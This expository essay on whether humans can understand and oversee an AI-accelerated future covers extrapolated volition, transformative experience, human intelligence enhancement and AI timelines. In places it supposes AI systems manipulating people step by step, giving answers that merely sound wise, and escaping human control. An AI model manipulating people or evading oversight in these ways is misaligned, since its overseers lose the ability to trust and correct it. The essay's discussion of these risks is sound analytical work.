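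Some of the modern world would need little explanation. Florence had many banks, so she would know why lenders turn away people who don't repay. Other parts might take years to learn, and she might never learn to program, but neither have most people born in 1990. She might also understand why a modern couple divorces and still think it wicked, but that is a disagreement about values. Her failure to foresee the present is poor evidence that she could not come to understand it, because foreseeing it required her to invent concepts that someone could now teach her.

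But the merchant has an advantage that people facing an AI-built future may lack. Humans made almost everything she has to learn about, so someone has already understood nearly every idea behind it. That may not be true of a world designed by AI systems. Such a future could differ from the present more than the present differs from 1500, and some of the differences might be impossible to teach to humans. Vinge's claim that human models must eventually be discarded is a version of this worry.

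We cannot rule this out from the history since 1500, because no mind greater than a human one helped build the world in that time. The little evidence we have comes from fields where machines already lead, and it is mildly encouraging. Grandmasters picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas, and the Riemann proof uses tools that people invented. But people also set the rules of chess and chose the axioms of mathematics. They might recognise much less in an economy that machines had designed for one another.

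The merchant also has an easier task than an overseer. She can live well once she knows how to use a phone and whom to ask about the rest. An overseer deciding whether to approve a new kind of power station needs to know much more, and by a deadline.

### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that as much change as separates 1967 from 2000 may soon happen in far less time. They ask readers to imagine everything they would expect by 2125 if technology kept advancing at the last century's pace, and then to imagine it all happening in ten years.

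Forethought says the amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. At that rate, it would grow 400-fold in two years and 8,000-fold in three. Once AI can do much of the work of human researchers, the total amount of research should rise very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this would be enough for a century's progress in a decade, even if AI did not improve itself, computing power stopped growing, and efficiency gains slowed.

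More thinking leads to new technology faster in some fields than in others, since a drug trial still takes years however quickly a proof can be checked. So in the compressed century, some fields would probably advance much faster than before while others stayed close to their old pace.

Even an uneven speed-up would leave people little time to learn. At ten times the usual speed, the 33 years that Kahn and Wiener tried to foresee would take 40 months. A child who started school at six and left at eighteen would live through 120 years of change, as if she had started in 1906 and left in 2026. American regulators took nearly five months to explain the flash crash, which would be long enough for about four years of change.

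Nobody would need to learn all of it, and AI tutors might teach far better than schools do now. But the merchant from Florence could learn from people who had grown up in the world she was trying to understand. In a compressed century everyone would be a newcomer, and the only teachers who already understood the new world might be AI systems. Like the vault owner, people would then not know whether to believe what the machine told them.

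She could also spend ten years on her education, because nothing important depended on when she finished. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that the faster change would bring a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, on matters such as new weapons of mass destruction and the moral standing of digital beings. A parliament might have to decide what rights digital beings should have before most of its members understood what these beings were. If it decided wrongly, its members might understand the mistake ten years later, when it was too late to do much about it.

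## Extrapolated volition: leaving the verdict to wiser versions of ourselves

A parliament deciding the rights of digital beings this year would decide better if its members knew how they would see the matter after ten years of living with such beings. They can't ask their future selves, but Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an AI that would predict what people would want if they were wiser, and then act on that prediction. These wiser people would have better minds than anyone alive, but they would exist only as predictions, so nobody would need to be enhanced first.

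### Lives that nobody has tried

In his 2003 essay *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason for wanting this kind of help. He thinks humans can access probably only a tiny part of the thoughts, feelings and activities that are possible. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy, and people may be equally unable to imagine life with a far greater mind.

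Bostrom borrows a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis. Roughly, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully and were thinking as clearly as possible. A life that nobody today wishes for could therefore be good for people today, much as music can be good for a child who has never heard any. It could also be worthless, and the theory implies that nobody could tell yet.

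The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, finds a similar problem in an ordinary decision, whether to have a first child. Her argument has four steps:

1. To choose rationally, you must put at least a rough value on each possible outcome.
2. People deciding about a first child usually want to choose by what having one would be like for them.
3. You cannot know what it is like until you have done it.
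4. So you cannot put a rational value on it, and neither having a child nor staying childless is a rational choice if you make it on this basis.

For the third step, Paul uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Until then, she cannot say whether the sight will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

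The first step is ordinary decision theory. A bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 is worth $2.50 on average (half of $105 minus half of $100). A prospective parent may know the chances of some outcomes but has no values to multiply them by. More cautious rules do not help, because someone who picks the option with the least bad worst outcome still has to know how bad each option's worst outcome is.

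Having a child also tends to change what parents care about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person in this way and also teaches something that nobody could learn without it. Even if prospective parents correctly estimate the value of having a child, they might be using standards that they will later reject.

### Can other people tell you?

The obvious reply is to ask people who have had the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, provides at least some evidence of what being a parent is like. In an example from other philosophers, everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it but nobody can describe what they saw, and it still seems rational to look.

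Paul answers that a person who has had a similar enough experience has already been through the change. In the box case, someone who relies on other people's reports is no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for her, but that may not matter much to a person who only wants to choose well.

The reports themselves are a bigger worry. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, describes a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say it is wonderful. They may be sincere, but the change could have turned them into people who enjoy being vampires, and you are deciding whether to become such a person.

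Another reply uses higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A woman who doesn't know what parenthood is like may still want to become someone who puts a child first. She can then rank two future selves without knowing how either would feel. But such preferences can favour staying the same. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The rich older man would presumably disagree, and the young man's wishes don't show which of them is right.

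Richard Pettigrew would weigh the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, so both men's preferences would count. Paul objects that this treats a person's future self as a third party with a vote.

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul suggests choosing for the sake of discovery. On this view, a person would choose to have a child because they want to find out what that life is like and who they will become. This makes sense for one person, but it is a weaker reason for a whole society to take an irreversible step, because a terrible future offers as much to discover as a good one.

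Chang's *Transformative Choices* goes further than these replies and suggests that cases like Paul's raise no difficulty for standard accounts of rational choice. Even if they do, Paul sets moral considerations aside and argues only about choices based on what a life would feel like. People today can object to a future in which one family owns everything without knowing how it would feel to live there. But they should be much less confident about whether an unfamiliar kind of mind would have a good life.

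### From Mill's judges to predicted ones

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a way to compare lives when most people have experienced only one of them. He wrote that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both would prefer. He thought such judges would rather be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool, and that a fool who disagreed knew only his own side of the question.

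Mill's method requires someone who has tried both lives and remembers the first one fairly. A greatly enhanced mind might remember being human about as well as an adult remembers being three. Yudkowsky's proposal does not require anyone to try the enhanced life first.

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in a clear sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. An AI would extrapolate Fred's volition by predicting what he would want after changes much larger than learning one fact.

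In the full proposal, the AI predicts what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. The prediction also assumes that they are more like the people they wish to be. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI should not count it as something Fred wants. Finally, the prediction assumes that people had "grown up farther together", because their views depend on whom they argue and live with.

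The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agree, which is why Yudkowsky calls the volition coherent. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If the smaller group cared seven times as much per person, it would win 70 to 60. But the essay gives no scale for measuring how much people care, and the result could depend heavily on which scale the programmers chose.

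Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

The AI should be more willing to heed a distant self's warning than to follow that self's instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make everyone fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

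He had second thoughts about fixing such rules in advance, because a rule that demands wide agreement could make it hard to agree on a better rule. He meant the whole system only as a starting point, to be replaced by whatever predicted humanity would choose. If their wishes were too chaotic to determine an answer, the system should shut down safely instead of guessing.

### A slower way to ask

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill prefer to let actual people do the thinking. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best. People would take irreversible steps only after this period, which he calls the long reflection.

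People in a long reflection would publish their arguments, and others could object, change sides or notice that a whole generation had followed a fashion. Yudkowsky's system would produce a conclusion without the centuries of debate. He guesses that displaying the AI's reasoning would harm people, because they should invent their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated selves. Hiding the reasoning would protect their independence, but it would also remove the best evidence that the AI had extrapolated them correctly.

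A long reflection has different weaknesses. Somebody has to hold back impatient governments and companies, possibly for centuries, and might abuse the power to do so. A long reflection also can't help with a decision due next month, and neither can the diamond report's plan to leave the verdict to later people. Yudkowsky wanted his system to give humanity emergency help and time to grow up, so that system might make a long reflection possible.

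### When your wiser self approves of something dreadful

Suppose such an AI predicts that a wiser Maria would welcome a future without grief. In that future, bereaved people have a treatment that leaves their memories intact but ends the pain within a day. Maria's mother died last spring, and the idea appals her. She thinks people who stop grieving overnight cannot have loved the person they lost.

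She might wrongly assume that the treatment also weakens love for the living, and change her mind on learning that it doesn't. Or she might change her mind only after years among people who have had the treatment, when she sees that they love one another as much as anyone did before. Yudkowsky compares this kind of situation to Americans in 1800 looking ahead to 2000. He thinks most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition itself if they had known it would lead to this.

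The wiser Maria might also have a reason that the present Maria lacks the concepts to express. Or the AI might have mistakenly removed much of the predicted Maria's capacity for attachment while making her calmer and better informed. The approval would then come from someone who has little in common with the present Maria.

Maria would feel the same horror in each case, so she can't use it to tell which one she is in. Yudkowsky expects that something about the future will horrify people today however well things go, just as the twentieth century would have shocked people in the eighteenth. He therefore takes seriously the question of whether people in the past should have a veto over the future.

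Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But an unenhanced judge would have the same problem that the system was meant to solve. A Last Judge from 1800 might have rejected the world of 2000. A judge tolerant enough to accept any strange future might also accept Maria's, even if it came from a faulty extrapolation. He leaves open whether the system would need such a judge.

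Maria could ask the AI to work in stages instead. It would first predict what she would think after one more year of study and explain why. If she found the reasons good, it would go on to the next year. This should expose a factual mistake quickly, and it would show her where she could no longer follow the reasoning. The AI could still manipulate her, just as a skilled recruiter can lead someone a long way by small steps.

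She could also support offering the treatment without requiring it, and insist that it be reversible. This would be sensible under all four explanations, though people might feel pressured to take the treatment if employers began to expect mourners back at work the next day. If her wiser self had instead warned her against something she liked, she would usually have less to lose by listening. But even a warning can do harm if it stops people from using a cure.

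### How far to defer

People sometimes defer to a version of themselves that is in a better position to judge. They hand over their car keys before a party, for example, because they trust their sober judgement more than their judgement after drinking. A wiser self would probably also give better answers to many questions that people already ask, such as whether fish feel pain or how much the present generation owes to later ones.

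Deferring to a wiser mind is harder to make sense of when that mind has dropped the question. The Florentine merchant of 1500 might have looked forward to learning which planets cause plague. A modern doctor couldn't tell her, but could teach her about bacteria, and she would then see why it was the wrong question. If Maria's distant self has dropped a question, Maria may never be able to see why it was the wrong one. She would have to trust that self about what matters as well as about the answer.

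Maria would also need a reason to trust one way of extrapolating her over another. Stipulating that she "knew more" doesn't settle the choice, because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much equality is worth giving up for great art. The order of her experiences may matter too. If she spent ten years in a convent and then ten in a bank, she could end up with different values than if she did the reverse, and nothing makes either order the correct one.

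She can't settle this by choosing whichever method her wiser self would choose, because she needs a method to find out who her wiser self is. The resulting self's approval of the method isn't enough either, since people who have spent years in a cult often approve of how it recruited them. Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* makes a similar point about radical enhancement, which would change the standards people later use to judge whether they were right to enhance themselves.

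The view that a thing's value to you depends on what an idealised version of you would want usually attracts people who doubt that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. But if there are no such facts, they can't determine which idealisation is right, so Maria may have to decide for herself which of her possible selves to listen to. Chang distinguishes being changed by experiences that follow a choice from being changed by making the choice itself. Accepting a predicted self's values could well change Maria in the second way.

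This doesn't make every method equally good. If a hundred reasonable ways of extrapolating what Maria would want all predict that she would regret a decision, she has a strong reason to avoid it, even if they give different answers about what she should do instead. Yudkowsky himself says the system would have no moral authority and he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

### When wiser people disagree

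Extrapolating the volition of all humanity adds the problem that people disagree. Yudkowsky has some hope, because many quarrels depend on factual mistakes that would disappear if everyone knew more. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud wants the other to lose, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up.

But he admits that 80% of extrapolated humanity might be selfish. They could agree, for example, that anyone with a computer may create conscious beings on it and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing. He still refuses to write a list of rights into the system to prevent this, because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone. He expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

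This is the least convincing part of the proposal. A programmer who leaves out a ban on torture also makes a choice for everybody, and the victims in this example would have no say. Yudkowsky can reply that a wiser majority would probably add the ban, and that someone could switch the system off before it took control. Switching it off in time depends on a person recognising the danger.

He would let the programmers try again if the first extrapolation came out badly, but only about three times. Choosing among three results gives them roughly 1.6 bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them four. The more results they can choose from, the more likely the final one is to reflect their own values rather than humanity's.

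### Checking a person who never exists

An AI's makers could test some of its predictions by having it predict how a thousand people will feel about parenthood five years after having their first child, then waiting to compare the predictions with how those people actually feel. If the predictions were accurate, the AI would have learned something about how people change that those people could not have known in advance.

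They could not run this test on a Maria who has thought for ten thousand years, because she will never exist. An AI might predict ordinary changes correctly but, for distant selves, give whatever answer people today would find wise, like the human simulator in the vault example. In that example, there was at least a fact about whether the diamond was still on its pedestal, but if several ways of extrapolating Maria are equally reasonable, there may be no single fact about what her wiser self would want.

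A more detailed prediction might be more accurate, but it might also be conscious. The AI could then create and delete real people to ask their opinion. Yudkowsky would forbid such simulations, but worries that the ban might bias the results or stop the extrapolation from starting.

### What ants could want from people

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* covers the same problem from the stronger mind's side. Conitzer imagines humans who exist to do what ants want, judged by the ants' own concepts, and writes seven short memoirs by these humans. In each, the ants have succeeded in controlling people in a different way.

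| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Disease destroys colonies, and the humans have no idea why. |
| 2 | Anything that brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to spear them. |
| 3 | Study the world, but help only with the old tasks | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. |
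| 4 | Give the ants information | They can point out food and predators but cannot explain disease. |
| 5 | Take actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not make a fungicide. |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who stay on Earth. |
| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council debates what that is. |

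The seventh memoir describes something close to extrapolated volition. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for the travellers, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The memoir's author is a junior spaceship engineer who may submit theories of what ants want but hasn't had time to read the existing ones.

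Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would have to be very different from real ants. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would mostly reflect the council's own view of what is good for ants.

Conitzer thinks much depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligent AI might find them better than people could, and people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he asks whether they would accept its answer if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

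People have an important advantage over the ants because they can imagine a wiser self and say which kinds of change they would accept in it. Some of their present wishes also apply to things they have never heard of. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred comes from remote islands and knows nothing of paperclips or solar systems, but he still would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. A much stronger mind could understand and respect a person's wish to stay alive, or to be asked before being changed. It would have far less evidence about whether Fred would like to travel near the speed of light.

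The council could alter a few ants until they understood the question, then ask them. Conitzer's rules exclude this, since the ants must stay roughly as they are. Even without that rule, the other ants would have to decide whether the altered ones still spoke for them.

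## Enhancing people first: a proposal for keeping up with AI

Unlike Conitzer's ants, people don't have to stay roughly as they are. Some who fear advanced AI propose making a number of people much more intelligent, then relying on them to solve problems that may be too hard for anyone alive today.

### First a halt, then smarter researchers

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they propose that governments first shut down frontier AI development and that biologists then look for ways to raise human intelligence. A large number of enhanced researchers would then spend years or decades on alignment, the problem of making a superintelligent AI pursue the goals its makers intend, before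 anyone built one.

Yudkowsky and Soares call human enhancement the most promising of several plans that should follow a halt to AI development, though they are unsure it would work. They do not expect enhanced people to compete with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* opens with "No." It argues that engineers might in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but nobody starting in 1908 could have built one in time to compete with the Model T.

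Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers mainly for their judgement. Alchemists believed they were close to turning lead into gold, and could not tell this belief from real knowledge of how to do it. In most sciences, someone can try again after such a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would eventually expect an idea to work only when it would.

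Higher intelligence may not bring that kind of self-knowledge. Most people think they are less biased than others, and *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people who scored well on cognitive tests were, if anything, slightly more prone to think so. None of the participants was cognitively enhanced, so the plan could still work. An institute could also test its enhanced researchers by having them predict the results of experiments and counting how often they were right. Kahn and Wiener would have failed such a test. But a good record on ordinary experiments would be weaker evidence that the researchers could predict what a superintelligence would do, because nobody can practise that.

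tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives a shorter argument for enhancement. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of human extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. The first premise is doubtful, because a less intelligent species might never have managed to build dangerous AI at all. Smarter people could also build it sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this objection by putting the halt first, as long as the halt lasts.

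### Upgrading before control runs out

In *We have to Upgrade*, the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, is inevitable and that unenhanced people will soon lose control of it. Even if they kept control, he thinks they would lack the wisdom to use it. He concludes that people must become superintelligent themselves, probably through brain implants. He therefore wants enhancement to do nearly everything that Yudkowsky and Soares say it cannot do.

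In March 2023 he guessed that the upgrade would take about 15 years, with a wide margin of error, and that people had about six years of control left. Since that meant losing control around 2029 and completing the upgrade around 2038, he called for work to speed up the upgrade and delay the loss of control.

Most people who replied to his post thought the gap was wider. One said that even a method that already worked in chimpanzees would need about 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and testing before doctors could use it on people. Another had started a neuroscience PhD to enhance human intelligence, but left when substantial enhancement began to seem 50 to 75 years away. This commenter now works on delaying AI, believing that an extra year of effort delays AI by more than it speeds up enhancement.

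Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about both enhancement and AI, disputes the goal of keeping up with AI. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), he argues that enhanced people could keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, because AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same. A person joined to such a machine would soon contribute almost nothing. Enhancement could still help if it came early enough to improve the first decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. Shulman is close to Yudkowsky and Soares on that point, though he doubts that much enhancement will arrive in time.

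### Stimulants

Drugs are the only method that works within an hour. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined the results of many trials. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved test performance by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, those gains would be about 3 and 1.5 points, although most of the tests measured abilities such as recall and attention rather than IQ.

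Stimulants may help even less with harder problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, had 40 people choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On stimulants, people worked harder at the task, but the quality of their effort fell. A pill might well help a tired engineer check a safety report more carefully, but nobody has found one that would help the engineer understand a concept that was previously out of reach.

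### What ten embryos can buy

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already have their embryos' DNA read before choosing one. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. The average gain from picking the embryo with the highest score is roughly

gain = r × s × m,

where r is the correlation between the score and the trait, s is the spread among siblings, and m is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average.

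Siblings' scores have half the variance of scores in the whole population, so the spread is 15 ÷ √2, or about 10.6 IQ points. The best of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, so r, the score's correlation with IQ, is √0.043, or about 0.21. With ten embryos, the gain is 0.21 × 10.6 × 1.54, or 3.4 points. The paper's simulations with real genetic data gave gains of about 3 points for ten embryos and about 2.5 for five, the number a typical round of IVF produces.

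Five years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, had estimated a much larger gain, about 11.5 points from ten embryos. They used the same kind of calculation but assumed a far better predictor than anyone had. Most of the disagreement over embryo selection is about r, as this table shows:

| Assumed predictor | r | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
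| Karavani and colleagues' score | 0.21 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Gusev's estimate of the best possible score | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| A recent commercial score | 0.45 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Gwern's estimate of the best possible score | 0.57 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The geneticist Sasha Gusev's estimate, from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, rests on a large study of siblings. Among unrelated people, a score can look accurate partly because it reflects differences between families, such as wealth, which don't help a couple choose between their own embryos. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* notes that researchers find such family-level effects most often for cognitive traits.

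The commercial score seems to exceed Gusev's limit. Its makers tested it on siblings too, and found a correlation of only about 0.36 with results on a 13-question reasoning test. After correcting for the test's unreliability, they estimated a correlation of 0.45 with underlying ability. That correction is reasonable in principle, since such a short test measures ability badly, and it accounts for most of the excess over Gusev's limit. But the makers have kept the details of the score secret, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

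None of these gains is guaranteed. Karavani and colleagues calculated the effect of selecting embryos with a genetic score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ, more than their actual score did. The highest-scoring of ten embryos from average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, but anything from 88 to 125 would be unsurprising, and about one such child in four would fall below 100. Gusev points out that a person's IQ score typically changes by eight points when they retake the test a month later. IVF also loses embryos at every stage, and Gwern estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that, with the predictors of 2016, these losses would cut the gain to less than one point.

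A small average gain could still matter across a whole population. If everyone's IQ rose by seven points, the share of people above 145 would roughly quadruple, from about one in 740 to one in 177. A gain that broad would require nearly all parents to use IVF, and hardly any do so by choice. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports warnings from professional societies that the screening is not ready for clinics.

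Repeating the selection would help much more than choosing from more embryos, since the best of 1,000 is only about twice as far above the average as the best of ten. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them, and select again, repeating this for several generations without anyone being born. Shulman and Bostrom thought ordinary selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, while stem-cell methods might allow very large changes. Forecasters cited in *Iterated embryo selection* expected the first birth from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells in the mid-2030s. In polls, between 13% and 28% of the public approved of selecting embryos for intelligence, though IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF birth in 1978.

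### Editing genes, and an IQ of 1,000

Gene editing would let parents give a child variants that neither of them carries. Gwern calculates that correcting the most influential common variant in one study would add about half an IQ point. A gain of 15 points would therefore take at least 30 edits, and many more in practice because the other variants have smaller effects. Geneticists often know only which stretch of DNA contains the variant that matters, so an edit might change a nearby variant that has no effect.

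In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu estimates that changing all the variants at once would raise intelligence by very roughly 100 standard deviations, to an IQ above 1,000. Biopolitical Times notes that Hsu co-founded a company that screens embryos, so he has a stake in the subject, but his arithmetic is easy to reproduce. If we tossed 10,000 coins, one for each variant, the average would be 5,000 heads and the standard deviation 50, so all heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. In this analogy, everyone alive is a near-average toss, so there is plenty of room above us.

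Each extra variant that raises intelligence may not always add the same amount. Thousands of variants affect height too, and assuming that their effects always add up gives absurd results. Karavani and colleagues give the average man's height as 176 cm and the standard deviation as 6 cm, so a man 100 standard deviations above average would be 7.76 metres tall. He would weigh about 86 times as much as an average man of the same build, but his bones would be only 19 times as large in cross-section and would probably break. Geneticists have measured the effects of variants in ordinary people, where adding them up works fairly well. They have no data on people with nearly all of the variants, and nobody knows what would fail first in a brain.

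IQ also ranks people against one another. Among eight billion people, the top rank is an IQ of about 195, so an IQ of 1,000 does not correspond to any performance a test could measure.

Breeders have nonetheless taken animals far outside their original range. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised old and new breeds of chicken on the same feed, and at eight weeks a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much as one from 1957. Fast-growing chickens also have more trouble with their legs and hearts. Breeders could see these problems because each generation grew up before they bred the next. Iterated embryo selection would skip that step, so a harmful combination of genes could build up over several generations before anyone noticed.

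Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal doesn't depend on Hsu being right. They ask for researchers slightly better than the best who have ever lived. That is a much smaller extrapolation than 100 standard deviations, but still well beyond what choosing among ten embryos could produce.

### Implants and copied brains

Implants could in principle help people who are already adults, which would avoid the wait for children to grow up. So far they restore lost abilities. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) describes systems that use AI to decode brain signals so that people who cannot speak can communicate and people who cannot move can control their surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that healthy people can already take in information quickly by reading it off a screen. An implant that did better would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and neuroscientists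 do not know how the brain stores these.

Shulman also argues that a faster connection between people and AI would not help much, because people would still think at the usual pace and an AI that wanted to help would understand ordinary speech. He considers it unwise to give an AI that nobody trusts the ability to write to human brains. He sees one possible use in diplomacy, where American and Chinese leaders might use brain readings to confirm that each was telling the truth about an AI treaty.

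The most ambitious case for implants, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong titled *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, proposes connecting the brains of a small group of experts. A program would first learn how each brain responds to sights and touch, then learn to predict what the person is about to say or write. Finally, it would link two people. They would talk for months while also sending each other their thoughts, correcting misunderstandings aloud until they rarely needed to speak. The post estimates that, if the hardware already existed, a group of ten would have about a 30% chance of carrying out a "pivotal act", a single step that removes the danger from AI.

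That is a large proviso, because the proposed hardware would have about a million times the resolution of a device with 256 electrodes. The evidence for the software is also thin. The post's author cited a study in which a decoder was 68% accurate, but a commenter pointed out that the decoder only had to choose among ten short phrases that the person had been told to say. The author agreed that this was a misreading but still expected better hardware to make up the difference. The proposal also relies on enhanced people to save the world by thinking clearly, yet the post puts their chance of avoiding immediate psychotic symptoms at 75%, and of then avoiding lasting ones at 80%. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance of immediate or lasting psychotic symptoms.

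Brain emulation would have much larger effects. A copy of someone's brain running 1,000 times faster could do ten years' thinking in under four days, and there could be thousands of copies. Shulman thinks emulation could go further than any other method, since people could also improve the copies gradually. But he expects that scientists who understood parts of the brain well enough to copy them could use that knowledge to build an AGI first. The AGI might then be what invents emulation, which would be too late to help anyone decide whether to build AGI.

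### A child born in 2027

Suppose a couple choose an embryo this month. Their daughter will be born in the autumn of 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and, if she wants to be a scientist, finish a doctorate in about 2054.

In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. On that forecast, such AI may exist before the girl can sit up. In a debate the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, when she would be 12 or 13. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters expected a much longer wait for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Among experts who assumed this would happen by 2100, the median date was 2050,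 when the girl would be 22 or 23 and probably still a student.

These forecasts concern different milestones, but embryo selection would come too late for all of them, and methods that first need new technology would come even later. If laboratories could produce the first child by iterated selection in 2036, that child would finish a doctorate in about 2063. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would therefore have to last roughly 30 to 40 years before the enhanced researchers started work, unless someone finds a way to enhance adults. Shulman doubts that enhancing adults will be easy, because many of the genes behind differences in ability act while the brain is developing.

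A halt that long would also give ordinary researchers 40 more years. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that extra time doesn't help people who can't recognise a correct solution, and alchemists had centuries. But the alchemists' successors eventually worked out chemistry with much the same brains, by improving their instruments and methods and checking one another's work. If a halt can last 40 years, it could be valuable even if no one becomes smarter.

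### AI assistants as the quicker route

People can use an AI assistant without having surgery or waiting for an enhanced child to grow up. But the assistant doesn't improve the user's brain, and may make it slightly worse if people stop practising what it does for them.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some of them an ordinary chatbot while they practised mathematics. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students who had no chatbot, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. A second version gave hints that teachers had helped to write instead of answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot.

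Adults can fail to learn for the same reason. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those who worked alone scored 67%. The AI users were not significantly faster. Among them, those who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who just had the AI write the code.

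Experts may also lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics might explain some of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the change took only a few months.

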